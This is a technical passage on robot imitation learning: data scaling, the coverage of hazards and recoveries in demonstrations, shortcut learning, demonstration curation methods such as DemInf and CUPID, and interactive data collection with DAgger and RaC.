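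According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), a meta-analysis of many robot-learning studies found broadly similar improvements with data, model size and computing power. But scaling exponents vary too much between tasks for an engineer to reuse a published one. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) extends Lin, Hu and colleagues' design from one category of object to arbitrary categories. The policy identifies the objects from boxes drawn around them in the image.

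### What pretraining saves

The π0 and π0.5 models have the same basic architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining, so comparing them gives some idea of how much pretraining helps. Chand and Villa Floran fine-tuned both on small numbers of LIBERO demonstrations. π0.5 reached the same success rates as π0 with two to five times fewer demonstrations. On the long tasks, π0.5 reached a success rate of 63.5% with 25 demonstrations spread over ten tasks, while π0 reached 49.8% with 100. On one set of short tasks, the two models were nearly equal when fine-tuned on all 432 demonstrations.

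Newer pretrained models did not always need less data. Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 44.8% of rollouts on one set of short tasks after 25 demonstrations, while its successor N1.6 reached 30.8% after 50. These comparisons include only pretrained models, so they do not show how much data robot pretraining saves.

Toyota Research Institute (TRI) compared policies trained from scratch with pretrained large behavior models, which learn many tasks from one large dataset. TRI's *pretrained large behavior models accelerate robot learning* reports pretraining on almost 1,700 hours of robot data, followed by 1,800 real rollouts and over 47,000 simulated ones. In difficult settings with varied conditions, the pretrained policies learned new tasks with three to five times less data than those trained from scratch. *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models*, which describes the raw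 results, states that the trials were blind and randomised, which makes this stronger evidence than most comparisons of robot policies.

In the full study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) also varied the pretraining data, using a quarter, half or all of TRI's own tasks and then adding data from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many kinds of robot. When the team fine-tuned on 15% of a new task's demonstrations, performance rose with each addition. The team suggests that less pretraining might be enough when there are plenty of demonstrations of the new task. Cowling's results fit this pattern, since π0.5 was far ahead of ACT with 25 demonstrations but had no clear advantage with 100.

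Performance can improve slowly as pretraining data grows. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports an average score of 0.28 without pretraining, 0.47 after 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 after 250,000 and 0.58 after a million. Going from 100,000 to a million demonstrations therefore cut the gap to a perfect score by about a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.42. At that rate, halving the gap would take nearly a thousand times as much data. The study reports a correlation of −0.99 with a power law, but the fit has only four points. One of them is the model without pretraining, which the researchers placed at the number of fine-tuning demonstrations because a logarithmic scale has no zero.

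Pretraining on ordinary images matters even for policies trained without data from other robots. In one of Lin, Hu and colleagues' pouring experiments, the policy scored 0.90 with a fully fine-tuned pretrained image encoder, 0.03 with an encoder that started from random weights, and 0.00 with a frozen pretrained one. How much data pretraining saves therefore depends on how much of the network the engineer retrains.

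### Dataset sizes in 2026

Cowling's 200 demonstrations total 57 minutes, and TRI's pretraining data are about 1,800 times as long. In 2024, Lin, Hu and colleagues described Open X-Embodiment as the largest open dataset, with over a million recorded runs from 22 types of robot.

Companies now report much larger private collections. Gao and colleagues list over 270,000 hours of real manipulation data at the company Generalist AI, nearly 160 times as much as TRI used. The figure comes from a 2025 company blog post without peer review. They also list a driving study that used 500,000 hours. Prediction error fell as a power law in the amount of data for Generalist AI and in computing power for the driving study. In the driving study, performance also improved in simulation or on the road, where the policy's actions affect what happens next.

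Hours alone are a weak measure of what a policy can learn. Gao and colleagues point out that robot recordings are highly correlated, so much of a large dataset can act like repeated data. A robot that packs the same box for a year produces thousands of hours of recordings with little variety. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues at TRI and Tsinghua University write that gaps in the coverage of available robot data still limit how well large behavior models generalise.

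### The cost of cutting failures tenfold

If failures fall as $N^{-a}$, dividing them by ten requires multiplying the data by

$$\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}} = 10^{1/a}$$

The table applies this formula to the fitted exponents. For Lin, Hu and colleagues, the quantity to reduce is the distance from a perfect score, which is related to the failure rate but not equal to it.

| Task | What increases | Exponent a | Data needed for a tenfold reduction |
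|---|---|---|---|
| Peg with 10 mm clearance | Demonstrations | 0.72 | 24 times |
| Placing the mouse | Environments, each with a new object | 0.68 | 30 times |
| Pouring | Environments, each with a new object | 0.58 | 53 times |
| Peg with 5 mm clearance | Demonstrations | 0.35 | 720 times |
| Peg with 4 mm clearance | Demonstrations | 0.19 | 180,000 times |

Each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate multiplies the data needed again. For pouring, two such reductions would take about 2,800 times as much data, or some 90,000 environments instead of 32. A policy can therefore look close to reliable early on the curve, when most of the data has yet to be collected. After its failure rate falls fivefold, from 50% to 10%, it must still fall a hundredfold to reach 0.1%.

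The log-loss bounds described earlier give similar orders of magnitude. Under them, cutting error tenfold takes ten times as many demonstrations if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and a hundred times as many if the expert's actions vary. These bounds do not cover new rooms.

Extending a fitted power law this far also assumes that failures keep falling towards zero. Lin, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some error may remain however much data they add, but six points were too few to estimate how much. For example, if worn gripper pads caused the robot to drop 1% of bottles, more recordings from new kitchens would not bring the failure rate much below 1%.

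### What a scaling curve leaves out

Suppose a fraction q of the situations a robot meets are of a kind that its demonstrations never include. Its overall failure rate is then

$$F = (1-q)\,F_{\text{covered}}(N) + q\,F_{\text{uncovered}}$$

More demonstrations of the usual kind reduce failures in the situations the data covers, but they reduce failures in uncovered situations only if the policy happens to extrapolate better. Suppose 1% of situations are uncovered and the policy fails in half of them. Reducing the failure rate in covered situations from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1% lowers the overall rate from 10.4% to 1.5% and then to 0.6%. The overall rate can't fall below 0.5% unless the policy improves in uncovered situations. A test restricted to covered situations would miss this limit and show a tenfold improvement each time.

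Testing in new rooms helps, but only with the kinds of variation those rooms contain. The eight test environments of Lin, Hu and colleagues had unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and objects. Success there shows that a policy can pour despite a new tablecloth, but it is little evidence of how the policy would respond to a person bumping the table. The tests also used capped bottles with no water in them, so nothing could spill.

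Lin, Hu and colleagues deliberately kept people out of their demonstrations, and they advise anyone collecting such data to keep other moving things out of the camera's view so that the recordings are cleaner. A policy trained this way has no example of what to do when a hand reaches for the mug during pouring. The fitted line suggests that a near-perfect score on the mouse task would take 1,191 environments, but recording that many under the same rule would still not provide such an example.

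## What the demonstrations must cover and how good they must be

Two operators might pour from a bottle into a mug in exactly the same way, but if a hand reached for the mug, one would stop and the other would keep pouring. If nobody reaches for the mug while they record, their demonstrations are identical, and training on either set gives the same policy. That policy cannot match both operators when a hand does appear.

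### What the recordings leave undecided

The example illustrates the identification argument. In statistics, data identify a quantity if only one value of it is consistent with them. The argument has three premises:

1. Demonstrations show the expert's actions only in situations that came up during recording.
2. Two experts can act alike in all those situations and differently in others.
3. Behaviour cloning uses no information about the expert except the demonstrations. With the same network, starting weights and random numbers, identical demonstrations give identical policies.

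It follows that the demonstrations cannot determine which expert the policy will match in an unrecorded situation. If the two experts would take actions a₁ and a₂ there, then for any policy π

$$\lVert \pi(o)-a_1\rVert + \lVert \pi(o)-a_2\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert a_1-a_2\rVert$$

so the policy's action differs from at least one expert's by half the distance between them or more. If one operator would hold the bottle still and the other would tilt it by 20 degrees a second, every policy is wrong by at least 10 degrees a second for one of them. More demonstrations without a hand in view do not change this.

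The policy's behaviour there depends on its inductive bias, the tendencies that come from its network design, starting weights and training method. One image network may ignore the hand and pour, while another may produce a motion that neither operator would make.

The second premise seems too strong, because policies often act correctly on observations that were never recorded. Almost every observation in a rollout is of this kind, since no two camera images are the same pixel for pixel. Policies can still act correctly because similar situations usually require similar actions, and networks tend to respond to similar images in similar ways. This works for a mug that stands two centimetres further left, but it fails where a small change in the image requires a very different action, as when fingertips appear at the rim of the mug.

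Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, prove a bound with the same gap in it. Let D be the divergence between the policy's and the expert's action probabilities, and suppose training keeps it below β wherever the expert can go. If the policy is outside that region with probability q, then

$$\mathbb E[D] \;\le\; (1-q)\,\beta \;+\; q\,\mathbb E[D \mid \text{outside}]$$

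Better training lowers β, but nothing in the bound limits the last term.

### Why expert recordings contain few hazards

Competent demonstrators avoid danger, so their recordings rarely show how to respond to it. For example, a driver who always brakes 20 metres before an obstacle never demonstrates the emergency stop needed at 5 metres.

If an operator drops a bottle once in 1,000 runs, a set of 200 demonstrations has an 82% chance of containing no drop. If the policy trained on those demonstrations drops the bottle in one run out of ten, it will face a dropped bottle about 20 times in 200 rollouts. With a more careful operator, who drops the bottle once in 10,000 runs, the chance that the demonstrations contain no drop rises to 98%.

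Engineers then often remove the few failures that do occur. In *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) assume that every demonstration they score has completed the task, as do Belkhale and colleagues in their analysis. Kieto dropped short windows of driving unless one direction, such as left or straight, covered at least 60% of the frames. This also removed some moments when the car enters a turn.

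If failures are put back into the data as ordinary demonstrations, behaviour cloning copies them. For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), an operator recorded two runs from each of 100 starting positions, in one putting a can in a bin and in the other tossing it outside. A policy with memory succeeded 70% of the time when trained on all 200 runs, compared with 100% when trained on 200 successful runs. Two reinforcement-learning methods that also received success labels succeeded 45% and 6% of the time. Recordings of hazards need to show a correct response, which a recording of the accident alone doesn't provide.

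### Whether pretraining fills the gap

A common reply is that large pretrained models have a good inductive bias because they were trained on millions of images and up to a million robot recordings, so they may respond sensibly to situations missing from a task's demonstrations.

A policy's starting weights affect what it does with new objects and rooms, as results from the previous section show. Pretraining reduced the data that Toyota Research Institute's policies needed for new tasks, and Lin, Hu and colleagues' pouring policy scored close to zero when its image encoder started from random weights.

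Pretraining does not always produce sensible behaviour. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three simulated policies trained on the Open X-Embodiment collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three reached for a Coke can instead. The spoon and can tasks came from different parts of the collection, and the policies apparently chose the task based on how the scene looked.

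Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two sets of demonstrations from a real robot arm. In one set, a camera at viewpoint A filmed the robot carrying out instruction C. In the other, a camera at viewpoint B filmed it carrying out instruction D. The policy could therefore fit the demonstrations perfectly by relying on either the instruction or the viewpoint. When the researchers gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. Across tests with the pairings swapped like this, π0 succeeded only 20% of the time, despite its language pretraining.

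In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations that included sloppy runs and an unreliable way of doing a task. The model performed better when they removed these demonstrations, so its pretraining had not made it ignore them.

The reply does show that behaviour outside the demonstrations is not arbitrary. However, pretraining data are also recordings, so the identification argument applies to the two datasets together. If no robot in either dataset stopped for a hand, the recorded actions do not show whether a robot should. Web images teach a network to recognise hands, but recognising an object does not establish how to handle it, as Gao and colleagues note about a new cup. The successes above also concern new objects, rooms and tasks, so they are weak evidence about hazards, where the right action may be the opposite of the usual one.

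### Shortcuts in fragmented datasets

The viewpoint rule is a case of the causal confusion described earlier. Xing and colleagues call it shortcut learning and trace it to how laboratories assemble large robot datasets. Each laboratory records its own few tasks in its own room with its own camera positions, so a policy can infer the task from the background.

They measured variety in 27 parts of Open X-Embodiment. For each part, they took the first image of every run, turned it into a vector u of length one, and calculated

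$$\text{diversity} = \frac{1}{\mathbb E\big[e^{-t\lVert u-u'\rVert^2}\big]}$$

over pairs of images u and u′, where t sets how close two images must be to count as similar. If all the images are the same, the value is 1. The robot datasets had far less variety than common image datasets. Even DROID, which its makers recorded at 13 institutions to increase variety, was several orders of magnitude lower. The parts of the collection also hardly overlapped, whereas ordinary image datasets were intermingled.

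Xing and colleagues then calculated how much an irrelevant factor v, such as the viewpoint, reveals about a relevant factor u, such as the instruction. Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large parts with no viewpoints or instructions in common, and that viewpoint and instruction are independent within each part. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 for independent factors and 1 if each determines the other, is then

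$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where C is the sum of the four entropies, in bits, of u and v within the two parts. With one viewpoint and one instruction in each part, C is 0 and the viewpoint reveals the instruction completely. With four of each, equally common, C is 8 and the value falls to a third.

Overlap between the parts also lowers the mutual information. Xing and colleagues recorded a third object from both viewpoints as a bridge between their two sets. If each part is half bridge data, the mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4. On the real arm, π0's success in the swapped tests rose from 20% to 75%, and the shortcut disappeared. Software that redrew each image from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%. This is useful when nobody can record more data, but the robot still took the shortcut in some trials.

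More variety in the demonstrations made the policy worse when it tied two factors together. In simulation, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but used each viewpoint for only one task. The network could then identify the task from the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. A small vision-language-action model trained on these data never succeeded in tests that swapped the viewpoints between tasks. An engineer who adds hazards to a dataset has to avoid the same mistake. If every recording with a hand in view comes from one laboratory with a blue table, the policy may learn to stop for blue tables instead of hands.

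### Planning route coverage in CARLA

Kieto's simulated driving study shows what planned coverage involves. The first version used about seven minutes of manual driving. Kieto recalls that the policy could follow a road but collided in about one of ten rollouts, mostly in situations with little data. Kieto then recorded hours of driving with an autopilot, but it chose its direction at random at junctions, so the data contained too few turns.

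The final version used a program to control which turns the data contained. For every starting point on the map, the program followed the road to the first junction and listed the possible turns. It placed the car there with a small random offset and let the autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It then used the car's change in heading to determine which turn the autopilot had made, and kept the recording only if that turn was still needed. It tried up to 20 times per starting point. This produced 448 recordings, totaling about 3.3 hours.

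The hours that the resulting policy drove without a collision included held-out routes. Kieto also saw it drive in a town with curved multi-lane roads, although its demonstrations came from two small towns of two-lane streets and T-junctions. This is encouraging, but the policy may have learned to follow lane-centre points rather than to read the road. It received these points in addition to the camera images, and some were drawn in the images as markers. The points were calculated from the simulator's map and the car's exact position, so they exist in every town.

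We also can't tell from the study how much the route program helped, because the amount of data changed between versions along with its coverage. Kieto proposes training on subsets of 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours from the final recordings, which would measure the effect of quantity. Isolating the effect of coverage would require comparing planned and unplanned recordings of equal length. The program varied only routes and starting positions. It kept the target speed at 18 miles an hour and disabled lane changes, so adding more routes would not have taught the policy to overtake.

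### Why wide coverage is not enough

Recording more varied situations can make the recorded actions worse. To separate the two, Belkhale and colleagues define action divergence as the difference between the policy's and the expert's action probabilities in a given situation, and transition diversity as the variety of situations that can follow from one situation and action. For example, a nut may slip in the gripper by a different amount each time.

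They prove that action divergence limits how far the distribution of situations the policy visits, ρ_π, departs from the expert's, ρ_E:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) \;\le\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\;\mathbb E_{o\sim\rho_\pi^t}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot\mid o),\pi_E(\cdot\mid o))\big]$$

The first step has weight H and the last has weight 1, because an earlier difference can affect more steps. The average is over the situations the policy visits at step t. Training measures the divergence only in situations the expert visits, so good coverage means that the situations the policy visits overlap with those the expert visits.

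To test the effect of variety, Belkhale and colleagues used scripted experts in two simulated tasks, steering a point round an obstacle and fitting a square nut on a peg. In some datasets they added random noise to the motion, so the script had to respond to each disturbance and the recording showed the correct response. In others they added noise to the script's actions, which produced the same spread of situations but made the recorded actions wrong by a random amount.

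Disturbed motion generally improved the policy, but too much of it lowered success on the nut task, probably because the recordings became too thinly spread. Noisy actions were only moderately worse than disturbed motion when demonstrations were plentiful, and even helped up to a point. With few demonstrations they were much worse. A simple calculation shows why. Squared-error training averages the recorded actions in similar situations, and the average of n noisy actions is off by about

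$$\sigma/\sqrt{n}$$

The noise shrinks about 32-fold with 1,000 examples but only threefold with 10. Replacing the network with a transformer, which can represent more complicated behaviour, did not remove the problem.

Real datasets show the same conflict. According to Hejna and colleagues, DROID was one of the largest and most varied datasets available, but OpenVLA's developers gave it much less weight in training because it lowered performance. Poorly supervised operators may be one reason, but nobody has established the cause.

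### Operators of different skill

Human demonstrations vary in more complicated ways than random noise. Mandlekar and colleagues had six operators control a simulated arm over the internet, two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Each recorded 50 successful demonstrations per task. The researchers trained one network that used only the current observation and another with memory of earlier ones. The table gives success rates in per cent for placing a can in a bin and fitting the square nut on its peg.

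| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from experienced operators | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
| 100 from adequate operators | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| 100 experienced and 100 inexperienced | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |

Adding the inexperienced operators' recordings to the experienced ones lowered success for the network without memory and raised it for the network with memory. Whether a demonstration is good enough therefore depends on the policy that learns from it. The better network, the one with memory, still benefited from higher-quality demonstrations. It fitted the nut in 84% of rollouts when trained on 200 demonstrations from a single experienced operator, and in 73% when trained on a mixed set of the same size.

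Belkhale and colleagues looked for simple measurements that would explain such differences. On the nut task, demonstrations averaged 190 steps for the experienced operators and 350 for the inexperienced ones, whose data led to less success. The variance of actions in similar situations was a poor guide to success, since it was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.062 for the experienced operators and 0.061 for the inexperienced ones. The inexperienced operators sometimes grasped the nut itself instead of its handle, a difference in strategy that a comparison of single steps can miss. The variety of recorded situations was also a poor guide to success.

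Mandlekar and colleagues also compared ways to choose among a policy's saved versions, called checkpoints. They tested every checkpoint in 50 rollouts and reported the best. If they had instead picked the one with the lowest held-out error, or the last one, success would have been 10% to 100% lower in relative terms. Chance explains some of this difference. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 70%, the best score among them would average about 84%, and a checkpoint chosen without regard to the scores would appear 17% worse. But chance cannot explain the largest drops, which are consistent with Cowling's finding that held-out error can be a poor predictor of rollout success. Reporting the best checkpoint also makes the success rates in the table somewhat too high.

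### Scoring demonstrations by predictability

Curation means choosing which demonstrations to train on. *TUCO* (2026), a study of simulated demonstrations, groups curation methods by whether they measure a demonstration's own properties, its effect on a policy, or how much it repeats other demonstrations. It lists many recent examples of each.

DemInf, the method of Hejna and colleagues, uses only the recordings. It scores them by the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

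$$I(S;A) = H(A) - H(A\mid S)$$

Here H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The score is high if the actions vary over the dataset but are easy to predict from the situation. Without the first term, a robot that never moved would score best.

The method first trains two small networks that compress each observation and each action chunk into a short vector. For every recorded step, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest other step, counting two steps as close only if both their observations and their actions are close. It then counts how many observations, n_s, and how many actions, n_a, lie within that distance when considered separately. The step's score, up to constants, is

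$$-\psi(n_s+1)-\psi(n_a+1)$$

where ψ, the digamma function, grows roughly like a logarithm. If similar situations led to similar actions, the nearest neighbours are close and the counts are small. If operators acted differently in similar situations, the search has to go further, includes many more observations, and gives a lower score. Finally, the method averages the scores over each demonstration and discards the lowest.

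Hejna and colleagues do not discard individual steps, because the most important ones can score badly. On the nut task, scores were high while the arm moved freely and lowest during the grasp, where it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper will close.

In simulation, filtering raised success on the can task by more than 10% over training on everything, and DemInf was the only method tested that improved the nut task. On two real tasks, half the recordings contained deliberate mistakes such as dropped objects or jerky motion. Filtering out half the data helped the robot put dishes in a rack, but training on everything was slightly better for putting a pen in a cup. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the harder task needed more images to learn from, even if the actions recorded with them were poor. Each policy for the real tasks was tested in only 15 trials.

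### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

CUPID, the method of Agia and colleagues, scores recordings by their effect on rollouts. It trains a policy on all the data, runs it, and assigns each rollout τ a result R of +1 for success or −1 for failure. For each action a′ in a rollout and each recorded step (o, a), it estimates how the probability of a′ would change if training gave the recorded step slightly more weight:

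$$w = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid o')^{\top}\, G^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(o,a)$$

G contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which the method approximates. The score of a demonstration ξ is the average over rollouts of

$$\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(o',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(o,a)\in\xi} w$$

A recording gets a low score if it made the actions in failed rollouts more likely and a high score if it supported successful rollouts. The engineer removes the lowest-scoring recordings and trains again. Agia and colleagues needed 100 rollouts in simulation and 25 on a real arm. Scoring the recordings takes about as much computation as training.

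One of their tests comes close to a safety problem. A robot had to get a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and placed it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed in the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The cameras could not show this change. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials. DemInf scored the pick-and-place demonstrations lower because their motions varied more, and the policy trained on its selection still relied on sliding.

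In another test, a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and one way of pulling usually appeared with a white background in the recordings. CUPID raised success from 44% to 84% by removing recordings that linked the two. Another method, which compared images from successful and failed rollouts, identified the book stacked on top as the cause of failure instead of the background.

CUPID found the problem with the bin because the researchers had tested the changed bin. If they had run rollouts only on the original bin, sliding would have succeeded and its recordings would presumably have scored well. The method also needed the pick-and-place demonstrations to be in the dataset already, since curation cannot add an action that nobody recorded. The amount of data it could safely remove varied by task. In simulation, 15% of the recordings were enough for lifting a cube, while on the nut task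 removing almost any demonstration lowered success.

More recent papers disagree about the benefits of selecting demonstrations. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) selects recordings of other tasks to add to a small target set. It scores them by running the pretrained policy on them, without training or gradients. On three benchmarks, it matched the success of slower methods that measure how recordings affect performance. *CuraEval* (2026) compared filtered sets with random subsets and with the full data, using Mandlekar and colleagues' recordings and a fixed training budget. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found no filtered set that beat the full data. One apparent benefit reversed when the same training runs were evaluated with a different procedure. These comparisons used exact object positions instead of camera images, which may explain part of the disagreement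 with Hejna and colleagues. They are still a good reason to doubt small gains reported from single comparisons.

### Whether filtering removes recoveries

Suppose an operator misses a grasp, backs off, and succeeds on the second try. The recording is longer and less smooth than a clean run, and its actions are harder to predict. Common quality scores would rank it low for these reasons, yet it may be one of the few recordings that show how to recover.

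Such scores are already in use. *CuraEval* describes one data pipeline that measures jerkiness and another that sorts T-shirt-folding demonstrations by duration, and it warns that choosing smooth or efficient runs may remove useful coverage. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations and discards a fixed fraction from the bottom of the ranking, even if every demonstration is useful. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) examines whether scores identify harmful recordings or only unusual ones, and concludes that scores based on actions alone miss the structural defects that make policies worse.

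A standard test may not reveal the harm from filtering out demonstrations of recovery. Suppose 20 of 200 demonstrations show a missed grasp and a second try, and a filter that discards the 50 longest removes all 20. If the policy misses 5% of its grasps, and would have recovered from four out of five misses had it trained on those demonstrations, filtering lowers its success rate from 99% to 95%. In 25 rollouts, that is about one extra failure, which is easy to attribute to chance or to overlook if the policy improves in other ways.

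The evidence that filtering removes recoveries is indirect. The bin experiment shows that a quality score can favour smooth but fragile behaviour, though picking up the bin was an alternative strategy, not a recovery. The inexperienced operators' long recordings improved the network with memory, as expected if they contained useful corrections, but they may have helped for other reasons. A direct test would count recoveries before and after filtering, then start rollouts from a missed grasp.

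Keeping every clumsy recording also causes problems, because behaviour cloning copies the missed grasp along with the recovery. This may be why removing deliberate mistakes helped in the dish task. The useful part of such a recording begins after the mistake, when the operator responds correctly to the situation it created. A single score for the whole recording cannot separate the mistake from the recovery. *TUCO* cites newer methods that score single frames or segments, but the low scores of ordinary grasps suggest that recoveries would also score badly if the criterion were predictability. An engineer could avoid this by marking the recoveries first and exempting them from the filter. The marked segments would still cover only the mistakes that operators made, and a policy can make others.

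## Collecting data on mistakes and recoveries

Operators and trained policies make different mistakes, so ordinary demonstrations are a poor source of recoveries, even if engineers keep the clumsy ones. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1% sample of the DROID collection and found that only 3.68% of the recordings contained a recovery, in which the robot returns to an earlier, familiar situation. Operators could stage failures to add more recoveries, but Hu and colleagues doubt that staged failures would resemble a policy's own.

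Five other methods collect or construct such data. They differ in who controls the robot and where the correct action comes from.

| Method | Who controls the robot | Source of the correct action | Main cost | Danger during collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | The policy | The expert labels every observation | Labelling time | Poor early policies act freely |
| Human takeover | The policy, until a person steps in | The person's own control | Constant attention | The person may react too late |
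| Noise injection | The expert, with random disturbances | The expert | Less efficient runs | A disturbance may come at a bad moment |
| Synthetic perturbation | Nobody; software alters recordings | A calculation | Engineering work | None |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy | None; a reward scores the outcome | Many trial runs | Failures are part of the training |

### DAgger

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the method of Ross and colleagues, collects the expert's actions in situations that the policy reaches on its own:

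1. The expert performs the task, and a computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task while the computer records every observation.
3. For each observation, the expert gives the action they would have taken. The robot does not carry out these actions.
4. The computer adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 several times, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

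Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game whose track floats in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were all alike. After five rounds of DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right against one. The cloned policy often got stuck in that position. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those images with the correct buttons, and later policies learned to get free.

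The expert can also share control during step 2, choosing each action with probability β, which falls each round. This keeps poor early policies from filling the dataset with situations that better policies never reach. In the Mario game, halving β each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the policy took over completely after the first round.

Labelling takes a lot of work on a real robot. Twenty rollouts of Cowling's ball task, at about 535 steps each, would need 10,700 labels per round. Labels may also be less accurate when a person provides steering angles that the car ignores, because the person gets no feedback on their steering.

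Step 2 is the main safety problem, because it puts an unreliable policy in control. The racing game returned a fallen kart to the centre of the track, but a van has no such reset. Sharing control through β helps only partly, because the expert is given control at random rather than in response to danger.

### Recoverability and the value of interaction

How much DAgger can help depends partly on whether the expert can undo a mistake. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected cost of the rest of a run if the robot takes action a in situation s at step h and the expert controls it afterwards. The recoverability parameter is the largest extra cost of one wrong action:

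$$\mu = \max_{s,a,h}\big(Q_h(s,a)-Q_h(s,\pi_E(s))\big)_+$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This is the quantity u from the earlier example of the car and the ditch. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give DAgger's guarantee for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. After n runs, and up to constant factors,

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi_E)\;\lesssim\;\mu H\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

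With 500 steps, 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 runs and μ = 1, the right-hand side is about 3.5 steps. If μ is 10, it is about 35. Behaviour cloning with log-loss needs no interaction, and when every step counts, its bound is of order $H\log|\Pi|/n$, which is also about 3.5 steps for the same values.

Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning for every set of candidate policies. Their proof uses a problem with two situations, two actions, two candidate policies and μ = 1, in which every method can lose at least order H/n. For example, suppose it snows on one drive in n, and the two candidates differ only in how they drive in snow. After n drives, there is about a 37% chance that none had snow, and the learner then has to guess which candidate is right. If the guess is wrong, every step of a snowy drive may be wrong. Interaction does not help,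 because the policy does not affect the weather and the expert can label only the situations that occur.

The result assumes that the steps of a task share parameters, as they do in almost all current policies. If each step has its own parameters, a version of DAgger has a bound of order $\mu\log|\Pi|/n$, which is 500 times smaller than cloning's in a 500-step task with μ = 1. A more important assumption, which many robots do not meet, is that one candidate policy matches the expert exactly. As an earlier section described, a policy that cannot avoid all mistakes may have to interact with its environment to learn which ones matter.

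Interaction can also make the learning problem easier. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to predict but the second step offers a simple correction. Cloning needs many demonstrations because it has to learn the first action, while DAgger can learn the correction from a few runs. They call the example somewhat contrived, but something similar may happen when operators approach a cup along many paths but all centre the gripper in the same way before closing it.

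Continuous actions are a further exception. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out that the distances used in the log-loss theory are too strict for continuous control. If the expert always turns the wheel by 5 degrees and the policy turns it by 5.001, the two never take the same action. The Hellinger distance between their runs is then maximal, although the car moves almost identically. Extra laps failed to help in the racing game, but this does not contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem, because the game had continuous steering and its policies were trained with squared error.

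### Human takeovers

In HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues, 2019), a person watches the policy act, takes control when it reaches an undesirable situation, and hands control back afterwards. The person's actions become training data. This is easier than labelling because the robot responds to the person's commands, and it is safer because the person can end a dangerous motion.

The protection depends on how quickly the supervisor notices a problem. If that takes one second, a gripper moving at half a metre a second travels 50 centimetres in that time. The data also contain corrections only for problems the supervisor recognised. If the supervisor doesn't consider a knife's path dangerous, they won't take over, and the run may enter the dataset as a success.

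Hu and colleagues found that takeovers without further rules contain few recoveries. Most people push the task forward from wherever the policy got stuck. In a simulated assembly task, their recordings had between three and ten times as many frames of such corrections as of recoveries, and the imbalance grew in later rounds. RaC therefore gives operators two rules:

- First move the robot back to a familiar situation, then complete the current part of the task.
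- End the run after the takeover.

A heat map on the operator's screen shows where the grippers usually were in the original demonstrations, so the operator knows where to return. The second rule, ending the run early, concentrates effort on the current part of the task. If the run continued, later parts would start from situations that the policy might not reach by itself. In simulation, ending the run early improved results even when operators did not follow the first rule.

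When a person takes over during a run, RaC trains only on the person's actions from that run, which avoids the problem described in the previous section of behaviour cloning copying the mistake along with the recovery. RaC also adds to the dataset, in full, the runs that the policy completes alone.

Returning to a familiar situation is often easier than finishing the task. A shirt can lie on the table in many acceptable positions, but the hanger has to go into the collar precisely. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, and the policy recovers from a failed attempt with probability r. If attempts are independent and the policy can keep trying, its overall chance of success is

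$$\frac{p}{1-r(1-p)}$$

At p = 0.6, this is 75% for r = 0.5 and 94% for r = 0.9. Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic, because a policy that gets the collar's position wrong once may get it wrong on every attempt.

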